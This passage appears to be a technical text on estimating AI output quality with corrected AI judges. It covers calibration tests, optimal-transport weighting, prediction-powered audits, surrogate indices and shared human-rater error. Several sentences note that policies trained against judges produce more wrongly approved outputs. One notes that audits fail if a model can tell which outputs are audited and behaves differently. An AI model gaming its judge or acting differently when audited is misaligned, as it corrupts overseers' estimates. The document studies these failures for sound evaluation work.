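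The copy, the larger model and the parallel-universe prompt all passed. The unhelpful policy failed with an average residual of −0.31, which means its calibrated judge scores were too high by almost a third of the scale, although the policy still ranked last. The calibration data came from a policy meant to be helpful, so they probably contained few answers as bad as the unhelpful policy's.

Passing the test rules out only large biases. If the residuals have a standard deviation of 0.2, the average of 100 of them has a standard error of 0.02. A bias of 0.31 would be obvious, but the test would detect a bias of 0.03 only about 16% of the time at the significance level the researchers used for four policies. Errors can also cancel out. If the judge overrates long answers by 0.1 and underrates short ones by 0.1, a policy that writes equal numbers of each passes, but a later version that writes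 only long answers would be overrated.

The researchers repeated the test on 257 programming problems, where unit tests provided the trusted labels. GPT-4o mini judged how likely each program was to pass.

| Policy | True pass rate | Average residual | Transport test |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, standard prompt (logging policy) | 87.4% | – | – |
| GPT-4o, expert prompt | 87.2% | – | Passed |
| GPT-4o, short prompt | 87.4% | – | Passed |
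| GPT-4o mini | 80.9% | −0.065 | Failed |
| Deliberately faulty code | 56.0% | −0.280 | Failed |

The two policies that passed had almost the same true value as the logging policy, so the calibrated judge had little difference to detect. Both policies with a clearly different value failed. Landesberg and Narayan attribute the failure on GPT-4o mini to the judge's bias toward its own output. The estimated pass rate, which is the true rate plus the overestimate, was 87.4%, exactly the logging policy's rate. A judge that can hardly tell working code from faulty code would produce the same result, because calibration would give nearly every program the logging policy's average. The researchers report that $s+t-1$, the denominator in the medical-test correction, was only 0.05 for judgments of code, which supports this explanation.

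In the Chatbot Arena experiment, the trusted labels came from another language model by the same developer, with the same instructions as the judge. If both models overrate confident or neatly formatted answers, that bias will not appear in the residuals. Human raters might have found larger errors in the policies that passed. Nobody had trained any of the five policies to score well with the judge. In experiments, optimizing against reward models and judges made overrated responses more common, so a calibration that works for a larger model or a new prompt may fail for a policy trained on the judge's scores.

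The direct method's advantage also depends on being able to run each target policy, which an evaluator who has only the log cannot do.

### Weighting responses by meaning

One way to avoid extreme weights is to compare policies by the features of their actions. In *Doubly Robust Estimator for Off-Policy Evaluation with Large Action Spaces*, Shimizu and Forastiere (2023) give the example of film recommendations. A log may contain few recommendations of a particular film but many of films with the same genre, director and actors. An earlier method by Saito and Joachims therefore replaces the probability ratio for the film with the ratio for its features. This estimate is unbiased if the logging policy covers the relevant features and those features account for the film's whole effect on the reward. Shimizu and Forastiere add a reward model, so the estimate is also unbiased if the model's predictions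 are right. In simulations, both methods' errors stayed low as the number of possible actions grew, while ordinary importance sampling and doubly robust estimation became much less accurate.

OTROPE, the method that Xiang and colleagues propose, applies a similar idea to text without using probabilities at all. An embedding model converts each prompt and response into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings are close together. The method then uses optimal transport, which finds the cheapest way to turn one distribution into another when the cost depends on the distance moved. Let $c_{ij}$ be the distance between labelled response $i$ and new response $j$, of which there are $N$. OTROPE chooses the amounts $\Gamma_{ij}$ to move and the weights $w_i$ by solving

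$$\min_{w,\,\Gamma\ge 0}\ \sum_{i,j}\Gamma_{ij}\,c_{ij} \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_j \Gamma_{ij} = w_i,\qquad \sum_i \Gamma_{ij} = \frac1N.$$

Because the weights are free to vary, the optimal solution matches each new response to its nearest labelled one. A labelled response's weight is the share of new responses closest to it. Suppose three labelled responses have residuals of −0.3, 0 and 0.1, and there are four new responses. Two are closest to the first labelled response, and one is closest to each of the others. The weights are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, and the correction to the average judge score is −0.125. In practice, the algorithm spreads each match over several nearby labelled responses to make the calculation easier. The weights add up to 1, so the correction cannot be larger in absolute value than the largest residual.

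Xiang and colleagues tested OTROPE on human preference labels from Chatbot Arena and from RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models. They estimated how often a target policy's responses beat those of a set of opponents. In Chatbot Arena, the 1,600 labelled responses came from Koala 13B, a much weaker model than the targets. Five small language models served as judges, and a learned rule combined their scores. The table gives the average absolute error over ten repetitions.

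| Method | GPT-4 (Arena) | GPT-3.5 Turbo (Arena) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (RewardBench 2) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet and humans (RewardBench 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling | 0.414 | 0.272 | 0.273 | 0.263 |
| Doubly robust | 0.088 | 0.065 | 0.125 | 0.129 |
| Unweighted residuals | 0.086 | 0.075 | 0.139 | 0.105 |
| OTROPE | 0.049 | 0.010 | 0.103 | 0.071 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 as judge, uncorrected | 0.153 | 0.228 | 0.159 | 0.164 |

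OTROPE had the lowest error in every column, and the corrected small judges beat a much larger uncorrected judge. For the mixed target in the last column, the small judges' error without correction was 0.256. Token probabilities were unavailable, so importance sampling and doubly robust estimation used weights from a classifier trained to tell the two policies' responses apart, which makes the comparison with those methods less direct.

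The results also depend on how the text is represented. The main experiments compressed each embedding to 128 numbers. With 64, OTROPE's error for GPT-3.5 Turbo rose from 0.010 to 0.076, close to the 0.080 for unweighted residuals. With simple word counts instead of embeddings, the doubly robust estimator matched OTROPE in one of four tests and beat it in another.

The proof that OTROPE converges to the true value requires the labelled responses to cover the part of the embedding space where the new ones lie. Xiang and colleagues checked this by comparing each new response's distance to the nearest labelled response with its distance to the nearest other new response. The two distances were about equal in Chatbot Arena. In RewardBench 2, the nearest labelled response was more than twice as far away for 94% of the new responses, and OTROPE's errors were larger and varied more between repetitions.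 In their simulation, the error rose from 0.24 to 6.2 as the policies moved further apart.

Even with good coverage, convergence can be slow. The error bound includes a term that shrinks as $n^{-1/d}$, where $d$ is the effective dimension of the embeddings. Xiang and colleagues estimate $d$ at 24 to 29. With $d = 24$, halving this term would take about 17 million times as many labels. As with ordinary doubly robust estimation, the weights matter little if the judge is accurate.

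The proof also assumes that the judge's error depends only on a response's embedding and changes gradually as the embedding changes. Factual mistakes can violate this assumption. Two medical answers that differ only in the dose may have nearly the same embedding. If the judge gives both a high score, its residual is near zero for the correct answer and large for the wrong one. If the log contains only the correct answer, OTROPE would then leave the wrong answer's score uncorrected.

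## Random audits that correct an AI judge

An overseer who can run the current policy can correct the judge by randomly auditing that policy's own outputs, without relying on labels for another policy's responses. The judge scores every output, the overseer gets trusted labels for a random sample of them, and the weighted average residual corrects the judge's average score.

Suppose the policy has produced $N$ outputs. Let $f_i$ be the judge's score for output $i$, $Y_i$ its trusted label and $p_i$ the probability that the overseer audits it. Let $A_i$ be 1 if the audit happens and 0 otherwise. The estimate is

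$$\hat V = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{A_i}{p_i}\,(Y_i - f_i).$$

This is the doubly robust estimator with the labelling probability $p_i$ as the propensity. Every output already comes from the target policy, so only the labelling is random, and the importance weight is $1/p_i$. Since $A_i/p_i$ averages 1, output $i$ contributes $f_i + (Y_i - f_i) = Y_i$ on average, whatever score the judge gave it. In the earlier bias formula, $\delta$ is zero because the overseer sets the propensities. The transport test uses such labels to decide whether to trust a judge, but the audit works even if the judge fails that test.

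The guarantee holds only if every output has some chance of being audited, auditors label every output drawn, the judge is not fit to those labels, and the labels are correct.

If every output is equally likely to be audited, the correction is the average residual, and the method is prediction-powered inference (PPI). PPI failed in the earlier example with responses A, B and C only because the labels came from a different policy. Chen and colleagues prove that PPI is unbiased for any number of labels. Their version averages the judge's scores over only the unaudited outputs, which makes little difference when a small share of outputs is audited.

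### An audit of 200 outputs

Suppose a policy writes 10,000 outputs and the judge approves 92% of them. The overseer draws 200 at random for expert review. Among these, the judge approved 23 outputs that the experts rejected and rejected 3 that the experts approved. The residuals are −1 for the 23, +1 for the 3 and 0 for the other 174, so their average is −0.10 and their standard deviation is about 0.35. The corrected estimate is therefore 82%. Its standard error is 0.35/√200 ≈ 0.025, so the 95% interval is 82% plus or minus about 5 percentage points.

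The experts' labels alone would also give an estimate. If 82% of outputs are good, the labels have a standard deviation of √(0.82 × 0.18) ≈ 0.38, so the same precision would take about 240 audits, which is about 40 (20%) more than with the judge's 10,000 verdicts.

A bad judge can make the estimate less precise than the labels alone. If half the outputs are good and the judge is right 60% of the time on both good and bad ones, the residuals have a variance of 0.4, while the labels have a variance of 0.25. The estimate is still unbiased, but it needs 60% more audits than ignoring the judge would. A refinement called PPI++ therefore multiplies the judge's scores by a number $\lambda$:

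$$\hat V_\lambda = \bar Y_{\rm audited} + \lambda\,\big(\bar f_{\rm unaudited} - \bar f_{\rm audited}\big).$$

Setting $\lambda = 0$ ignores the judge, and $\lambda = 1$ gives ordinary PPI. For yes-or-no verdicts and a large unaudited sample, the best $\lambda$ is the share of good outputs among those the judge approves minus the share among those it rejects. In the example, these shares are 87.5% and about 19%, so $\lambda$ is about 0.69. Matching the resulting precision with labels alone would take about 30% more audits, compared with 20% more for ordinary PPI.

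Chen and colleagues prove that, for yes-or-no labels and verdicts, the best $\lambda$ gives the lowest variance that any standard estimator can reach in large samples. For graded scores, a curve fitted to predict the expected label from the judge's score can do better. In simulations with 2,000 outputs, 20 to 200 labels, and judges that were 60% to 80% accurate, PPI++ gave intervals 35% to 55% narrower than plain PPI.

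They also tested the methods on 414 to 494 human votes for each of three pairs of chatbots, revealing a random 10% of the votes and repeating the draw 1,000 times. The 90% intervals from PPI++ were 0.27 to 0.30 wide and contained the true win rate about as often as they should. Plain PPI gave widths of 0.35 to 0.44, and the medical-test correction 0.76 to 0.96. But an ordinary interval from the 41 to 49 revealed votes alone would have been at most about 0.26 wide. The judges' verdicts were only weakly related to the human votes, and using those verdicts appears to have saved no labels here.

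A judge that agrees closely with people still needs correction. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) found that tests on raw judge scores often report differences that do not exist, and that for many measures of agreement on numerical scores, the risk is highest when agreement is "almost perfect". One likely reason is that even a small systematic bias looks statistically significant when there is little random noise. Arawjo's simulations suggest that a judge is worth using if its squared correlation with human labels is at least 0.4, and too poor to use if it is below 0.2. The judge in the example falls between these thresholds, at 0.24. Arawjo's software reports no statistics if there are fewer than 15 human labels.

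When labels are this scarce, it may be worth accepting some bias to reduce variance. In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) estimate the model's failure rate and the judge's error rates together, but confine the error rates to ranges that the labels make plausible. In the example, the experts rejected 36 outputs and the judge caught 13 of these, so the method would restrict the judge's catch rate to between about 28% and 46%. The method's mean squared error was up to about 9% lower than that of comparable methods. A version that fits separate error rates for different levels of judge confidence reduced the error by up to about 30% relative to the best alternative, with the largest gains when labels were fewest. However, the method gives up the guarantee, since the estimate is biased if the true rates lie outside the ranges.

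### Auditing suspicious outputs more often

An overseer can audit some outputs more often than others and still get an unbiased estimate, because the weights $1/p_i$ correct for the imbalance. Chen and colleagues give the general formula, in which the chance of an audit may depend on both the output and the judge's verdict. They leave testing it to later work.

Suppose a second AI judge disagrees with the first on 2,000 of the 10,000 outputs, and most of the first judge's errors are among them. The overseer audits 100 of these 2,000 and 100 of the other 8,000.

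| Group | Outputs | Audits | Weight | Average residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judges disagree | 2,000 | 100 | 20 | −0.50 |
| Judges agree | 8,000 | 100 | 80 | 0.00 |

The weighted correction is (20 × 100 × −0.50 + 80 × 100 × 0) / 10,000 = −0.10, the same as before. Without weights, the 200 residuals would average −0.25 and the estimate would be 67% instead of 82%. If the first judge is wrong on 60% of the outputs in the first group and about 1% in the second, the 95% interval narrows from ±5 points to about ±3. Uniform sampling would need roughly 540 audits to match that.

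The estimate is most precise when each output's chance of an audit is proportional to the typical size of the residual left after the overseer corrects each group's average. The overseer has to guess this size in advance. A bad guess does not bias the estimate but can make it very noisy. If the overseer gave some outputs only a one in 1,000 chance of an audit, a single error found among them would move the estimate by 10 points. If some outputs had no chance of an audit, the judge's errors on them would stay in the estimate.

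Cheap annotations can stretch the budget further if they are used to fit the judge and not to compute the residuals. *Budgeted Multi-Source Counterfactual Annotation for Off-Policy Evaluation* (Xiang, Eshragh and colleagues, 2026) studies this for contextual bandits. Experts or language models guess what reward an action would have earned, and these guesses help fit the reward model. The correction uses only observed rewards and known propensities, so biased guesses affect only the variance of the estimate.

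Poor guesses can increase that variance. Suppose the fitting data contain $m$ real rewards for an action, with variance $\sigma^2$, and the logging policy takes that action with probability $\mu$. Ignoring interactions between actions, one annotation with bias $\varepsilon$ and extra variance $v$ does no harm if

$$\varepsilon^2 \le (1-\mu)\left(\frac{m+1}{m}\,\sigma^2 - v\right).$$

With $\mu = 0.2$, four real rewards, $\sigma^2 = 1$ and $v = 0.25$, the bias can be as large as 0.89. If $v$ is above 1.25, the first annotation always hurts. In simulations, annotations with low bias and low extra variance steadily reduced the error, while those with high bias and high extra variance steadily increased it. Annotations with high bias but low extra variance reduced the error at first and then increased it.

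The researchers wrote an algorithm that decides which annotations to buy from which source. In a simulated clinic with four sources, it reduced the mean squared error by 20.58% compared with buying none. In a partly simulated test based on 6.1 million records from a tutoring platform, with three language models as annotators, the reduction was 10.77%. Both figures are for an overseer who knows each source's bias and variance. When the researchers instead estimated the bias and variance from 20 trial annotations per source for each situation and action, the reductions were 19.13% and 8.47%.

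### When auditors skip cases

Random selection keeps the estimate unbiased only if experts label the outputs drawn. Suppose they skip the hardest 10%, and the residuals on those would have averaged −0.5. The remaining residuals average −0.056, so the estimate becomes 86% instead of 82%. More audits would narrow the confidence interval but would not remove this bias.

*Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* (Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem when the available raters also differ from the people whose opinions matter. An AI judge rates each output in the persona of a human rater of a given age, sex and background. A model then predicts the human rating from the persona's rating, the rater's characteristics and the text. The correction weights each residual by how much more common that kind of rater and output is in the target population than among the completed ratings.

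Nobody set these weights, so the researchers have to learn them. If a kind of case makes up a share $t$ of the target population and its completed ratings make up a share $s$ of the source sample, the right weight is $t/s$. Estimating $t$ and $s$ separately and then dividing gives unstable results when $s$ is small. The researchers instead choose the weights $\beta$ that minimize the sum of $s\beta^2 - 2t\beta$ over all kinds of cases. The minimum is at $\beta = t/s$, so this method finds the right weights without dividing.

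They tested the method on fully simulated data and on two sets of real conversations, PRISM and DICES. For PRISM, GPT-5 rated helpfulness in place of humans. DICES has real human ratings of harm, 25 for each of 300 conversations. The researchers varied the mismatch, the dropout rate and the quality of the persona ratings, with 40 trials per setting. The table shows how often nominal 95% intervals contained the true average.

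| Method | Simulated data | PRISM | DICES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of available human ratings | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| PPI++ | 3% | 0% | 1% |
| PPI with a learned curve for the judge's scores | 56% | 66% | 40% |
| Doubly robust, weights from separate models | 85% | 82% | 32% |
| Doubly robust, weights learned directly | 100% | 93% | 86% |

PPI++ failed because its equal weights were wrong. Learned weights fixed most of the problem, but they still left the intervals too narrow on DICES, and they assume that the recorded characteristics of raters and texts explain all the relevant differences. The dropout rates were realistic, since 15.4% of raters in the original DICES study failed attention checks and 6.9% of PRISM participants gave no ratings after the opening survey. An overseer who draws outputs at random and makes sure someone labels each one needs neither the learned weights nor their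 assumption.

### At best half the labels

How many labels a judge can save depends on the correlation $\rho$ between its verdicts and the trusted labels. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, define the saving as the number of labels needed without the judge divided by the number needed with it. They prove that for yes-or-no labels and verdicts and uniform random audits, no unbiased method that uses only these verdicts and labels can save more than a factor of

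$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}.$$

In the audit of 200 outputs, $\rho^2 = 0.24$ gives a factor of 1.3, which would not increase if the judge scored a million more outputs.

Their main theorem concerns a judge that is no better than the model it assesses. Let $b$ be the share of the model's outputs that are good, and suppose the judge agrees with the trusted label at least half the time but no more often than $b$. Then $\rho^2$ is at most one half, so the judge can at best halve the number of trusted labels needed.

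A judge that approves everything agrees with the labels a share $b$ of the time. Rejecting a bad output adds an agreement, and rejecting a good one removes an agreement, so a judge whose agreement is no higher than $b$ must reject at least as many good outputs as bad ones. Suppose a model is right on 900 of 1,000 questions. The most useful judge with 90% agreement rejects all 100 wrong answers along with 100 right ones, which gives $\rho^2 = 0.44$ and a factor of 1.8. A judge that approves every answer also has 90% agreement but saves nothing. In general the limit is $2b$, which approaches 2 only as the model's accuracy approaches 100%.

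The comparison between $b$ and the judge's agreement makes most sense when judging an answer is about as hard as producing it. If judging is much easier, the judge can make far fewer mistakes than the model, which raises the ceiling. The ceiling is 8 for a judge that makes a quarter as many mistakes as the model. Dorner and colleagues prove a similar ceiling for PPI with graded judge scores. The theorem doesn't cover auditing some answers with higher probability than others, but in their tests, adding a judge to sampling by group rarely reduced the number of audits needed by more than a factor of 2.

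In practice the savings were smaller still. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, the factor with yes-or-no verdicts exceeded 2 only when leading models of the time judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, where experts compare chatbot answers, the factor never reached 2 with GPT-4 as the judge. The judge in the worked example agrees with the experts 87% of the time, which is higher than the model's score of 82%, so the theorem does not apply to it, but its factor is still only 1.3. The large saving that Landesberg and Narayan reported does not contradict these results, because they compared a calibrated judge with labelling every response, not with using the same few labels alone.

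A judge helps least when it assesses models stronger than itself. Suppose a judge answers 70% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly, and two newer models get all of those right plus some others, for totals of 80% and 90%. If the judge's answers are used as the answer key, the 80% model scores 90% and the 90% model scores 80%, because every improvement on the judge counts as a mistake. Dorner and colleagues prove that this reversal holds for all such models, and that correcting the judge with trusted labels then reduces the number of labels needed by at most a factor of 1.125. An overseer who uses last year's model to judge this year's should therefore expect to need nearly as many expert labels as they would without the judge.

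### Failures too rare to find

Even when an audit's estimate is unbiased, a small sample can't measure rare failures accurately. If one output in 10,000 contains a serious failure that the judge approves, a uniform random audit of 200 outputs will find no such failures 98% of the time. In the other 2%, it will put the rate at 1 in 200, which is 50 times too high. These estimates average out to the true rate, but no single audit of that size gives it. Finding no failures in 200 outputs shows only that the rate is probably below 1.5%. At a rate of one in 10,000, an audit would need about 30,000 outputs to have a 95% chance of finding at least one failure.

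Auditing suspicious outputs at a higher rate helps if something about the failure looks suspicious. An overseer who reviews the 100 outputs with the worst scores will find a failure that ranks among them. If the judge gave the failure a good score, the remaining 100 audits, drawn at random from the other 9,900 outputs, have about a 1% chance of finding it. The estimate also assumes that the random draw doesn't affect the outputs, which is false if a model can tell which outputs will be audited and behaves differently on them.

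### New audits during training

An audit estimates the judge's average error only for the policy that wrote the audited outputs. Suppose developers keep training the policy in the example against the judge, and the approval rate rises from 92% to 97%. Adding the old average residual of −0.10 gives a corrected rate of 87%. But if training mainly made the policy produce more outputs that the judge wrongly approves, the true rate might have fallen to 80%. The average residual would then be −0.17, and only an audit of the new outputs would show it.

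*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that borrowed labels can lead to badly wrong estimates. Fiedler compared two small language models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on biology questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. Gemma 3 was actually 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but the judges were much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones when Gemma 3 had written them. With Mistral Large as the judge, raw scores put Gemma 3 12.7 points behind. The medical-test correction, using one set of error rates for both models, put it 33 points behind, with an interval from 19 to 49. The order was also wrong with Gemma 4 31B as the judge.

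The correction made the result worse because its denominator is small when the judge is poor, which magnified the error from applying one model's error rates to the other. PPI++ with separate labels for each model ranked the two correctly but estimated Gemma's lead at 13 to 15 points, and most of its intervals missed the true value. Labelling a random sample of questions should not cause a lasting error of this kind, so the cause may be an unlucky split of the questions into labelled and unlabelled sets.

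Developers can still use old audits to improve the judge by refitting it on all the labels they have, then computing the residuals from fresh audits of the current policy. The estimate stays unbiased, for the same reason that biased annotations did no lasting harm in the bandit experiments. Audits can improve training only through refitting, because subtracting the same 0.10 from every score doesn't change the ranking of outputs.

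Auditing 200 outputs at each of 20 checkpoints takes 4,000 labels and still leaves the difference between two checkpoints uncertain by about 7 points either way. Narrowing that to 2 points would take about 2,350 audits per checkpoint. Choosing the checkpoint with the highest corrected estimate also reintroduces the optimizer's curse. If all 20 were equally good, the highest estimate would be about 4.6 points too high on average, so developers need to audit the chosen checkpoint again on outputs that weren't used to choose it.

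## Outcomes that arrive late or are never seen

An audit can correct a judge only if someone can supply the true outcome, which may arrive years after the decision or never be observed. Evaluators then use a substitute, such as an early measurement or a human verdict, and the accuracy of that substitute limits how good the doubly robust correction can be.

### Predicting a long-run result

A government may want to know how a job-training program affects employment over nine years, but it usually has to decide on funding much sooner. In *The Surrogate Index*, Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025) estimate such effects from early results, using a method they first published in a 2019 working paper. The method combines an experiment with historical data on other people. The experiment records the treatment and the early results, while the historical data contain early and long-run results but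 not the treatment.

1. In the historical data, the analyst fits a function $m(s,x)$ that predicts the long-run outcome $Y$ of a person with early results $s$ and background $x$. This function is the surrogate index.
2. The analyst applies it to everyone in the experiment.
3. The average prediction in the treatment group minus the average in the control group is the estimated long-run effect.

This is the direct method, with the surrogate index as the reward model. Athey and colleagues also derive a version that only reweights historical outcomes and a doubly robust version that adds weighted residuals $Y - m(s,x)$ from the historical data. The weight on each residual is proportional to

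$$\frac{g(s,x)}{1-g(s,x)}\cdot\frac{e(s,x)-e(x)}{e(x)\,(1-e(x))}.$$

Here $g$ is the probability that a record with these values comes from the experiment, and $e$ is the probability that a participant received the treatment, given either their background alone or their background and early results. The first factor gives more weight to people in the historical data who resemble the participants. The second factor is positive if a person's early results are more typical of the treatment group and negative if they are more typical of the control group.

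All three versions require that treatment in the experiment was random, at least among people with the same background. They also rely on two stronger assumptions, surrogacy and comparability. Surrogacy means that among people with the same early results and background, the treatment gives no further information about the long-run outcome. Comparability means that the relationship between early results and long-run outcomes is the same in both sets of data.

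*Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) divides surrogacy into two conditions. The treatment must affect late results only through the early results, and no unrecorded factor may influence both. Motivation could violate the second condition if motivated people find work quickly and also keep it. The index would then overstate the effect of early employment on later employment, and it would overrate a program that pushes less motivated people into short-lived jobs. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) develops an alternative for cases with such hidden factors.

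### The California job-training trial

Athey and colleagues tested the method on GAIN, a program that helped welfare recipients in California find work. In the late 1980s, researchers randomly assigned 4,405 people in Riverside to the program and 1,040 to a control group. Over the next 36 quarters, the program raised average employment by 6.4 percentage points, with a standard error of 1.2.

To see whether early data would have predicted this, Athey and colleagues set aside Riverside's long-run outcomes. They fitted the index on 13,725 people from Alameda, Los Angeles and San Diego, ignoring who had received the program there. The early data covered employment, earnings and welfare receipt. The table gives the estimated effect on employment in percentage points.

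| Quarters of early data | Early employment effect alone | Surrogate index (DM) | Reweighted outcomes (IS) | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 | 4.3 | 4.4 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 | 6.3 | 6.5 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 | 7.1 | 7.3 |

The index came close to the nine-year result using only six quarters of data. The effect over those six quarters alone was nearly twice as large because the program's benefits faded. For earnings, the index estimated \$239 per quarter, compared with the actual \$249. This was slightly easier than predicting a separate later outcome, since the first six quarters make up a sixth of the nine-year average.

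The six-quarter index was also more precise than the nine-year comparison. The paper's abstract reports a 35% reduction in standard errors, which would otherwise require about 2.4 times as many participants. In the detailed results for employment, the standard error fell even more, from 1.2 points to 0.6. The index is more precise because it leaves out later changes in employment that the early results don't predict. But if the program affects those changes, leaving them out causes bias.

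The first row of the table shows how this bias affects the doubly robust estimate. With one quarter of data, all three surrogate methods estimated an effect of about 1 point, with standard errors of 0.2 to 0.3, but the true effect was 6.4. Athey and colleagues prove that when surrogacy fails, the three methods still converge to the same number, the treatment's effect on the index. Their close agreement is therefore not evidence that the estimate is right.

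Because Riverside's long-run outcomes were available, the researchers could test the assumptions directly. Among people with the same background and first-quarter results, those in the program still had long-run employment 5.2 points higher, which accounts for nearly all of the error in the first row. With six quarters of results instead of one, the difference was 0.4 points and not statistically significant.

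Comparability failed the test even with six quarters. Long-run employment was 1.1 points lower in Riverside than among similar people elsewhere. The estimate could still be accurate because a difference that applies equally to treated and untreated people cancels out when the analyst subtracts one group's average from the other's.

Analysts who need the method cannot run these tests, because they don't yet have the long-run outcomes. Athey and colleagues prove that the assumptions have no testable consequences in the data these analysts have. Without the surrogacy assumption, the six-quarter data are consistent with any effect from −18.6 to 12.4 points. The researchers therefore propose building a library of indices that have matched long-run results in several past studies.

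Some of this evidence comes from companies. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) found that, after the first month, index-based estimates were indistinguishable from effects on actual 18-month revenue. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023) studied experiments at Netflix and concluded that, under fairly reasonable assumptions, the benefit of running more short tests outweighed the greater reliability of long ones. But according to *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), some companies use the term loosely for a short-run effect multiplied by a conversion factor, which works only if effects fade or grow at the same rate each time.

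### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

Heart attack survivors with frequent extra heartbeats are more likely to die suddenly. Doctors in the 1980s had drugs that suppressed these beats, and the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested whether the drugs also prevented deaths. The investigators first gave patients the drugs and kept only those whose extra beats the drugs suppressed. They then randomly assigned these patients, for whom the treatment had already worked judged by the early measurement of extra beats, to continue on an active drug or take a placebo.

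The investigators stopped the part of the trial that tested two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide. *Preliminary report* (1989) records that after an average of ten months, 56 of 730 patients on these drugs had died (7.7%), compared with 22 of 725 on placebo (3.0%), or about one extra death for every 22 patients treated. The final count, in Journal Watch's *Final report CAST study* (1991), was 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo.

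*The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1990) notes that earlier pharmaceutical databases on more than 3,000 patients contained no sign of the danger. Comparing patients by how well the drugs suppressed their extra beats would also have been misleading. Patients whose extra beats were easy to suppress had a lower rate of death from arrhythmia than other patients, even after adjustment for differences such as age and heart function. Successful suppression was partly a sign of lower risk, so it would have looked beneficial even if the drugs did nothing to reduce deaths.

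A predictor can be exactly right in old data and still fail once doctors act on it. Suppose, for example, that heart damage causes both extra heartbeats and deaths, and the old data cover only untreated patients.

| Heart damage | Share of patients | Chance of frequent extra beats | Death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 50% | 80% | 10% |
| Mild | 50% | 20% | 2% |

The death rate is 8.4% among patients with frequent extra heartbeats and 3.6% among the rest. A model that predicts these two rates is perfectly calibrated. Doctors then give the first group a drug that stops the extra beats. The model predicts that the group's death rate will fall to 3.6%, but the heart damage remains, so the rate stays at 8.4%. If the drug is also toxic and kills 4% of the patients who would otherwise have survived, the rate rises to about 12%.

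In the old data, the model's residuals average zero both for patients with frequent extra beats and for those without, so a doubly robust correction based on those data would be zero however the analyst weights the two groups. The analyst can detect the error only from deaths among treated patients.

Statisticians use the term "surrogate paradox" for cases where a treatment improves an early measurement that is correlated with good outcomes but makes the outcome itself worse. Athey and colleagues describe a similar risk in advertising. If past advertisements were informative, people who clicked were more likely to buy the product. An index based on clicks will then overrate clickbait, which attracts clicks from people with no interest in buying. Adding time spent on the website to the index would probably reduce the error, because clickbait has less effect on that time. The risk is greatest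 when someone chooses treatments for their effect on the early measurement, as happens in RLHF, where the policy is trained to raise a reward model's score.

*Reappraising Use of Flecainide for Atrial Fibrillation and Ventricular Arrhythmias* argues that guidelines extended the trial's result to other heart diseases and related drugs without relevant data. Most patients in the trial had recently had a heart attack, and few had received procedures to restore blood flow.

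### When a verdict replaces the truth

The deaths in the arrhythmia trial eventually revealed the error. For some AI outputs, such as a long strategic analysis or a proof that no one can fully follow, there may never be an outcome that reveals an error. The best available label is then a human verdict.

Let $H_k$ be the verdict on logged output $k$, and let $b(x,a)$ be the evaluators' average error on output $a$ in situation $x$. The average verdict is $h = r^* + b$. The doubly robust estimate then uses $H_k$ in place of the reward $r_k$. As before, let $\delta$ be the relative error in the propensity. For each action, the direct method contributes $\pi\hat r$ and the correction contributes $\pi(1-\delta)(h-\hat r)$ on average. Their sum is $\pi\,[\,h+\delta(\hat r-h)\,]$. The second term is zero if the propensities are right, because $\delta=0$, or if the judge predicts the verdicts correctly,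 because $\hat r=h$. In either case,

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat V_{\rm DR}] = \mathbb{E}_\pi[h] = V+\mathbb{E}_\pi[b].$$

The estimate converges to the average verdict, so it includes all of the evaluators' shared error. Neither better weights nor a better judge can reduce this error, because the weights only determine which outputs the average covers and the judge's predictions cancel.

The data also contain no sign of the shared error, just as an ensemble's scores cannot reveal an error that all its members share.

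In the earlier audit of 200 outputs, the experts' labels gave an estimate of 82%. Suppose 7% of the policy's outputs contain a persuasive mistake that every expert misses. The true rate is then 75%. Having the experts review all 10,000 outputs would remove the sampling error but still give 82%. If the judge caught these mistakes, its residual on each would be +1, and the correction would add the experts' error back into the estimate.

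Training against the verdicts can also make persuasive mistakes more common. If their share rises from 7% to 15% while the approval rate rises from 82% to 88%, the true rate falls from 75% to 73%. An overseer who can justify an upper limit on the shared error can report a range around the estimate, but the limit has to come from outside the data.

### Improving the verdicts

One response is to help evaluators make fewer mistakes. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), hearing AI models argue for competing answers raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while AI judges had mixed results. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) found that a critic helped an AI judge only if the critic was better at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked its claims. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) notes a similar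 limit on AI assistance for human raters, who find it harder to add value once the AI alone is more accurate. These methods can reduce $b$ but do not measure the remainder. The debate experiments could measure accuracy only because the researchers knew the right answers.

### Experts who can only rule answers out

Some experts can reliably reject an answer without knowing the right one. A cardiologist may be sure that a patient's illness is not heart disease but not know what it is. Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, show how such rejections can give an unbiased estimate of an AI system's accuracy.

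Their method applies to multiple-choice questions whose $K$ options each fall in a different expert's field. For each question, the overseer picks an option at random and asks its expert whether it is correct. A "yes" identifies the correct option, while a "no" gives a complementary label, which only rules out the option that was checked.

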